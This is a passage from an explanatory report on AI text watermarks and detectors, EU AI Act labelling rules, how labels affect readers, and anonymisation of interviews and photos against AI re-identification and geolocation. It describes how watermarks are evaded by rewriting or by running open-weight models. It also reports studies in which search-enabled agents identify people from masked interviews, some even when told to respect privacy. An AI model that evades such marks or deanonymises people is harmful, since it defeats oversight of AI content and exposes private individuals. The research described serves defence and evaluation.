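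Text written without the key has an average word score of 0.5. A word's score depends on the words before it, so over many sentences "overcast" and "grey" are still each chosen half the time, and readers notice no difference.

To test a passage, a detector with the same key recalculates every word's score and counts the 1s. In 200 words without a watermark, the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. The table shows the results when the detector uses the lowest cut-off that wrongly flags at most 1% of unmarked passages.

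| Passage | Average count, unmarked | Cut-off | Average count, marked | Marked passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words, all free choices | 25 | 34 | 31 | about 26% |
| 200 words, all free choices | 100 | 117 | 125 | about 89% |
| 200 words, half of them forced | 100 | 117 | 112.5 | about 28% |

A forced word is one with no suitable alternative, such as the "4" after "2 + 2 =". In that case, both candidates are the same, so the key has no influence on the choice and the word only adds noise. Short passages, factual answers and computer code are therefore hard to detect.

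### What tests of watermarks have found

*Watermarking* (2026) describes a 2024 Google evaluation of about 20 million live Gemini responses, which found no significant difference in user feedback between watermarked and unwatermarked text. This is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, although Google ran the comparison itself and published only overall results. The evaluation doesn't show how often a detector would catch watermarked text.

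In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested how well the public version of SynthID-Text detects watermarked text from two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, it caught 39% of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. On code, it did little better than guessing. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because the models had so little choice in what to write.

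The watermark had no measurable effect on prose quality. It lowered the rate at which code passed its tests from 63.8% to 60.7% on one model and made no clear difference on the other. These results don't show how well the watermark in Claude or Gemini performs. Anthropic and Google may use different settings, and the researchers used a simple detector, while Google's public software also includes a trained one.

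A 1% error rate would be too high for some uses. A platform that checked 100 million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag a million of them. OpenAI raised this concern in 2024, when it explained why it had built a text watermark but not released it. A stricter cut-off would reduce false flags, but the detector would miss more watermarked text.

Even a correct detection shows only that a model was involved. If a journalist writes a true report in Polish and has Claude translate it, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every word. A false report that a propagandist writes without help has no watermark. Light editing usually leaves enough of the watermark to detect, but thorough rewriting removes it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out, because they control the software that picks the words.

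Ordinary readers can't yet check for Claude's watermark either. As of early December 2026, Anthropic offered its detector only to selected groups, including regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers and researchers. Each company has its own key, and no shared service checks a passage for every company's watermark, so a fact-checker with an anonymous article would have to ask each company separately.

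After Anthropic announced its watermark, some users feared that the company could use it to trace text back to them. Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing about the user or the conversation. The published method doesn't either, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and then see which key matched a leaked document. Outsiders can't tell whether a company does this without an independent audit of its keys. A whistleblower who used a model to polish a complaint might worry more about being traced than about readers knowing that AI was involved.

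### Guessing from style

Other detectors need no key or help from the developer. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, often using its perplexity,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where *p₁* is the probability the model gave to the first word, and so on. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. If it gave every word 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Models tend to choose probable words, so a detector treats low perplexity as a sign of AI.

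People who write in a second language may also rely on common words and standard phrases, which gives their writing low perplexity. Nemecek and colleagues cite this as the reason perplexity-based detectors have flagged non-native English writers unusually often. The finding doesn't apply directly to watermark detectors, because they don't rely on style, but tests in 11 languages found that watermarks were easier to detect in some languages than in others.

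Classifiers can also miss text from unfamiliar models. They learn patterns in the output of the models they were trained on, such as overuse of the word "quietly", and a new model may have different patterns. Users can change these patterns by asking a model to write in another style. OpenAI's early detector for GPT-2 had to recognise only that one model's text. In 2023 the company withdrew a more general classifier because its accuracy was low.

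Commercial detectors may have improved a great deal since 2023, but overall accuracy isn't enough to decide whether a school or newspaper should trust one. A detector could be 99% accurate on essays by native speakers and text from last year's models and still do badly on other text. Buyers need to know its false positive rate for writers like their own and its recall on text from models released after it was trained. Even then, a flag is a guess about authorship that the accused writer has little means of disproving, and it doesn't indicate whether the text is true.

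### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 50 of its AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. This summary draws on two European Commission sources, the legal text in *Article 50* and the guidance in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

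| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of generative AI | Mark text, pictures, sound and video so that software can detect their origin | Standard editing, source code, very short outputs |
| Deployers who make deepfakes | Disclose this clearly to anyone who sees or hears them | Less prominent disclosure for obvious art, satire or fiction |
| Deployers who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI wrote or altered the text | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

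Deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. They have to use a label that people can see or hear without special tools.

The Commission's guidance excludes source code from the marking duty, although Nemecek and colleagues assume that the duty covers code like any other text and note that outsiders can't tell whether companies mark it. The exceptions for deployers leave larger gaps. The Act doesn't apply to someone who makes a deepfake for their own amusement and posts it on social media, because they count as a personal user. An influence operation would normally have to label its work, but its operators already hide who they are and are often outside the EU. A hyperpartisan website could also claim the exception for reviewed text if an editor had approved a false article, although checking only the spelling and grammar wouldn't qualify as review.

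Article 50 also doesn't require a platform that only hosts other people's videos to read the marks in them. Indicator's audits suggest that platforms fail to show many labels, though the EU's separate rules for large platforms may put pressure on them to do so.

Little evidence exists yet on how well companies comply. Providers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. They now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Poland's enforcement office, the first national body of its kind in the EU, began work on 28 October, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also says that common technical standards for marking are still unfinished.

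Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code generally asks providers to combine several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). By 18 November it had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic had signed the part for providers. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and xAI had not, and would have to find another way to show the authorities that they comply. Signing commits a company to comply but doesn't prove that it does. Anthropic lists text watermarks on 19 Claude models, but says they may be unreliable on six older ones when a developer changes certain settings.

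Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and metadata marks on AI-generated content, and platforms must check uploads for them. In the United States, rules vary by state. California's AI transparency rules took effect in the same week as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Most of the known AI-made political ads in the midterms carried no disclaimer, even though the advertisers didn't hide who they were.

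Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is the same as for the AI Act's other bans, and more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI output. A label wouldn't make such an image lawful, because the victim is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake.

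### What labels do to readers

People respond to labels when they see them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they looked at faces with correct or incorrect labels. The labels affected how people processed a face before they had finished evaluating it, so a wrong label could make someone see a real person's photograph as artificial. But this was a laboratory test, and people scrolling through a feed may never open the kind of notice that YouTube put on the Post's video.

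Labels can also reduce belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of UK adults, so its results are more representative than those of most earlier experiments, which used volunteer panels. Half of the participants read a text labeled as AI-generated, and the others read the same text without the label. The label made people rate the text as less accurate but had few wider effects. Since the text was the same, people were reacting to its supposed author. This reaction would help against false articles but would also make readers trust accurate ones less.

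Sharing is harder to change than belief. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research that compared labels stating a post's AI origin with labels warning that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that stated only the origin had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with those posts, while warnings and labels that combined the two reduced these intentions more. The research measured stated intentions, which may differ from what people do on a real platform.

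The most worrying side effect of labels is that they can make people more likely to believe misleading posts without them. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people judging news posts with real or generated images relied on whether a label was present instead of paying closer attention to the claim. Labelling some AI images helped them reject false claims with those images, but made them more likely to believe false claims with real photographs and to be misled by unlabelled AI images. *Unspectacular Feed* reports the opposite error as well, in which people became more sceptical of true claims that came with a labelled AI image.

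Whether labels reduce false belief overall therefore depends on how many false posts carry one. Let *s* be the share of false posts with a label, *d* the fall in belief for those posts, and *r* the rise in belief for the rest. If people see all the posts equally often, labels help on balance only when

s × d > (1 − s) × r

If labels reach 10% of false posts and lower belief in them by ten percentage points, a rise in belief of just over one point for the other 90% would cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured these quantities together on a real platform, but the labelled share could easily be that low, because many false posts use real photographs or plain text, and platforms miss much of the AI content they promised to label.

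Better detection would raise *s*, but only up to the share of false posts that AI produced. Warnings that a post may mislead don't have that limit, since they can cover a real photograph with a false caption. They also leave accurate AI-made content unlabeled, but they are much harder to produce. Software can read a C2PA record in a fraction of a second, whereas a fact-checker may need hours to find out when and where someone photographed a flood, and many people may have seen the post by then.

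## Does anonymising text and images still protect people?

Labels and watermarks deal with misleading content. The closest equivalent for surveillance is anonymisation, which means changing a text or picture before release so that readers can't identify the people or places in it.

There are three main ways to anonymise text. The simplest masks names, places and dates. A stronger one has a language model rewrite the text, check what someone could still infer from it, and rewrite it again. The strictest, differential privacy, adds randomness and sets a mathematical limit on how much the result can reveal about any one record. This table shows the first two applied to an invented sentence.

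| Version | Text | Remaining clues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | I'm Hannah Price, I moved here from Cardiff in 2019, and I'm the only woman in Shropshire who restores church organs. | All of them |
| Masked | I'm NAME, I moved here from PLACE in YEAR, and I'm the only woman in PLACE who restores church organs. | Her sex and a very rare trade |
| Rewritten once | I moved here a few years ago, and I restore church organs. | The trade |
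| Rewritten twice | I moved here a few years ago, and I do specialised repair work. | Very few |

A web search might still find the woman in the masked version within a minute, because few women restore church organs. The last version hides her much better, but it is useless to anyone studying how organ restorers work.

### Masking names and places

Organisations that release interviews or chat logs often rely on software that masks names and similar details. *AgentDoxx* tests how well this works against agents with web search. The researchers chose 822 people who had identified themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. A model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person about using AI at work, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. Because they knew who each interview was about, they could check all the agents' guesses, which is rarely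 possible with real anonymous interviews.

The five best of 15 set-ups (each a model with particular settings) identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% even without web search, using what they had learned in training. An attacker could also discard most of the wrong answers by keeping only names given with high confidence. For the six strongest set-ups, 89% to 97% of those names were right, compared with 18% to 45% of all the names they offered.

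To compare protections, the researchers took 143 interviews that at least one set-up had identified and ran 12 set-ups on several versions of each.

| Protection | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names and similar details | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
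| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Telling the agent to respect privacy | None | 21.6% | 58.0% |

After masking, at least one agent still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. Masking has so little effect because most of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role alongside a mention of one of their projects.

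False details worked better, but some agents noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details also make the text unreliable as evidence and could lead an attacker to someone who has nothing to do with the interview.

The privacy instruction reduced average accuracy most, from 75.1% to 21.6%. Two set-ups never named the right person, but one still did so 58% of the time. When agents withheld the name, it was in their search results in 37% of cases, and their answers still described the person in some detail in 58%. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can also leave the instruction out.

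These rates don't apply to the general population, because everyone in the test had a public profile. When the researchers searched for the people behind 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, they found 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4%. The true share could be higher, since they had no list of names to check against.

### Rewriting and checking

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, developed the rewriting method after their earlier work on attribute inference. One model guesses personal facts from the text and explains its reasoning. A second model edits the passages that led to those guesses, and the first guesses again. After three rounds, accuracy had fallen from 66.3% to 45.3%. Some of the remaining accuracy was probably luck, since a guess about someone's sex is often right by chance.

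They also explain why counting removed details is a poor measure of privacy. Suppose someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. Software that removes one of these facts has removed half the clues, but a reader can still work out the writer's age from the other.

This method looks for a fixed list of attributes, such as age, location and occupation, and can miss a clue that matters for only one person. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, address this with a system called AURA, which works in three steps:

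1. An agent with web search tries to identify the person. AURA adds the kinds of clue it used, such as a research area or an unusual set of software, to the standard list.
2. Models rewrite and check the text as in the earlier method. AURA compares the result with the original to find the risky passages.
3. A model writes several replacements for those passages only. AURA picks the version that reveals least, and uses the amount of information kept to break ties.

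The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Three agents with web search then tried to identify the people from the anonymised versions. To measure how much information the anonymised versions kept, the researchers used 4,758 pairs of facts, each combining a fact about the person with one about how they use AI.

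| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Microsoft's Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| Asking a model once, with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| Asking a model once, with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |

Someone who simply asks a chatbot to anonymise a text therefore gets limited protection. Detailed instructions did worse than brief ones, probably because they also told the model what to preserve.

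When AURA used only the standard list of attributes, the agents identified between 3 and 14 people, so much of its advantage came from looking for clues specific to each interview. Even its best result, none out of 53, is compatible with a true identification rate of about 5%. Several models in the *AgentDoxx* tests are newer than the three agents used here and might identify more people. But these interviews were unusually identifiable, and most people would be harder to find even without anonymisation.

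### Adding randomness

AURA offers no guarantee against a better attacker, but differential privacy does. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, set out the definition for text. Leaving aside a small allowance for failure, a random method *M* has to satisfy

P(M(x) = z) ≤ e^ε × P(M(y) = z)

for any two inputs *x* and *y* and any output *z*. If ε is zero, every output is equally likely whatever the person wrote, so the output reveals nothing. The larger ε is, the more the output may reveal.

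A survey can protect people this way and still produce useful results. Suppose each person's phone reports whether they have used an illegal drug, but sends the true answer only three quarters of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who has used the drug as from someone who hasn't, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. One person's "yes" proves little, but if 40% of all answers are "yes", the share of people who have used the drug is about (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%.

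This is *local* differential privacy, because the phone adds the randomness before anyone else sees the answer. In the central version, a trusted organisation collects the true answers and adds randomness only to the statistics it publishes. That usually gives more accurate statistics, but the organisation still holds everyone's answers.

Randomness works much less well on a single interview, where errors can't cancel out across a large group. Li, Wen and Li also tested DP-MLM, which randomly replaces words. With ε at 10, the agents identified nobody, but none of the measured information survived. One rewritten passage began "compassion anderson hz vascular extant". At looser settings, the agents identified up to 13 of the 53 people, and no setting kept more than 59.3% of the information. AURA kept more information than the loosest setting and exposed fewer people.

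The formal guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. With ε at 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and DP-MLM's limit applies separately to each word or part of a word, so the limit for a whole interview is far looser. The guarantee did not rule out identification at that setting, and the interviews were safe only because they were unreadable.

The same ε can also mean very different things in different products, partly because some apply the limit to each word and others to a whole sentence. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues describe a short review that asks readers not to share the writer's name. With ε at 1,000, one method returned it almost word for word, while another produced a string of words starting "sues run barcelona". A buyer can't compare such products by ε alone and would need to test what an attacker can recover.

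### Changing pixels

Photographs pose a similar problem, since vision-language models can often work out where a photo was taken even if it shows no street sign or landmark. One defence alters the pixels in ways that people can barely see but that disrupt the model's analysis. *GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) changes each colour value by at most eight steps out of 255.

They first have a model describe the picture without mentioning anything that would reveal the place. An encoder turns the picture and the description into vectors, and the difference between them roughly represents the location:

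location ≈ picture − description

Software then makes 200 rounds of small pixel changes that move the picture's vector away from the location's and keep it close to the description's. It also targets objects that could reveal the location, such as a television tower.

Liu and colleagues could do these calculations only on encoders with public parameters, so the protection depends on whether commercial models respond to the same changes. The table combines their results with two later tests. The distance is 1 km except in the last row, where it is 0.5 km.

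| Model | Photographs | Located without protection | Located with GeoShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Street views worldwide | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | Street views worldwide | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Street views worldwide | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | Everyday pictures in California | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Everyday pictures in California | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Streets in European cities | 40.2% | 25.2% |

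GeoShield was much less effective against the newer models, but the photographs differed too, so the table can't show how much of the decline in effectiveness was due to the models. The fourth and fifth rows come from *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also tested GeoShield on street views. There, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 8.1% to 4.0%, but GPT-5's only from 5.1% to 4.0%.

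Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which makes its changes inside an image generator instead of editing the pixels directly. On the California pictures, it reduced the rate to 2.3% for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models still placed about a third of those pictures within 25 km of the true location, so the method hid the street much better than the city.

### Removing visible clues

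Another defence changes what the picture shows. In *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026), a model lists the clues to a photograph's location, other software finds them in the picture, and the user chooses which to remove. An image generator repaints those areas, and the model checks whether it can still infer the location. If it can, the process repeats.

Jin and colleagues supplied the last row of the GeoShield table. Gemini 3.1 Pro located 40.2% of the same 500 pictures to within 0.5 km without VeilLens, and 14.6% with it. VeilLens also reduced the rate for three other models, including GPT-5.2, from 11.4% to 1.2%. VeilLens used a different model, GPT-5, to find the clues, so these results are good evidence that the protection carries over to other models.

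The researchers set VeilLens to hide the city, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still placed 36.4% of the pictures within 10 km. More rounds of editing helped in a smaller test but changed more of the picture. Users also have to trust whoever runs the model that looks for clues, which in the standard set-up means sending the original photograph to an AI company.

GeoShift, a system by Shi and colleagues, changes the clues in a photograph so that they point to a different place. In one example, it makes a photograph of a ship in San Diego appear to come from Sydney by altering the flag and lettering and adding a faint false location stamp. Gemini-3-Flash placed 3.8% of the edited pictures within 1 km of their true location, down from 25.7%. With three guesses, it placed 9.0% within that distance.

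In about a third of the failures, the picture still contained something too distinctive to edit out. In the rest, the model detected that the clues didn't fit together. Such inconsistencies would be easier to detect across several pictures of the same house if the software moved each one to a different city. The method also turns a true photograph into a misleading one. That may be harmless in a holiday picture, but a journalist or human rights investigator couldn't use it without destroying the evidence.

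Shi and colleagues argue that editing location clues should protect images against new models better than pixel changes do, because every model is given the same altered sign. The results so far support this, but a future model may recognise a place from details that today's models miss. *GeoCloak* (2026) combines the two approaches, editing the clearest clues and using pixel changes for what remains. In tests, this also protected images against stronger models than the one used to plan the edits.

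### Collecting and publishing less

Anonymisation has to work against every model that people may later use on the published version. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people in the 143 interviews in *AgentDoxx*, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1%. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model, so the gap overstates how fast the best models improved. Still, an interview that passes a re-identification test today may fail one next year, and its publisher can't take back the copies.

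People and organisations can withhold risky material and still publish the rest. A health agency can release monthly counts of opioid posts and keep the posts private. *AgentDoxx* doesn't release its interviews because, although a model invented the conversations, the facts in them came from real people. The researchers plan to let others run tests through a controlled service instead. For photographs, Shi and colleagues suggest software that warns users when a picture's location is easy to identify, so they can decide not to post it.

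None of these steps protects people from the organisation that holds the originals. An employer that publishes anonymous survey results can still read the signed answers, which could also be stolen or disclosed under a court order. Only collecting less data or deleting it early removes that risk. When Google moved location histories onto users' devices, it could no longer answer the geofence warrants described earlier, whether or not courts allow them.

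Collecting less data also limits what researchers can learn. An interviewer who never asks where people work can't accidentally reveal it, but also can't find out whether nurses and teachers use AI differently. Collecting less now can't undo past disclosures. Someone who has posted under one pseudonym for ten years can delete the account, but not the copies that other people have saved or the facts that a model has already learned from the posts.
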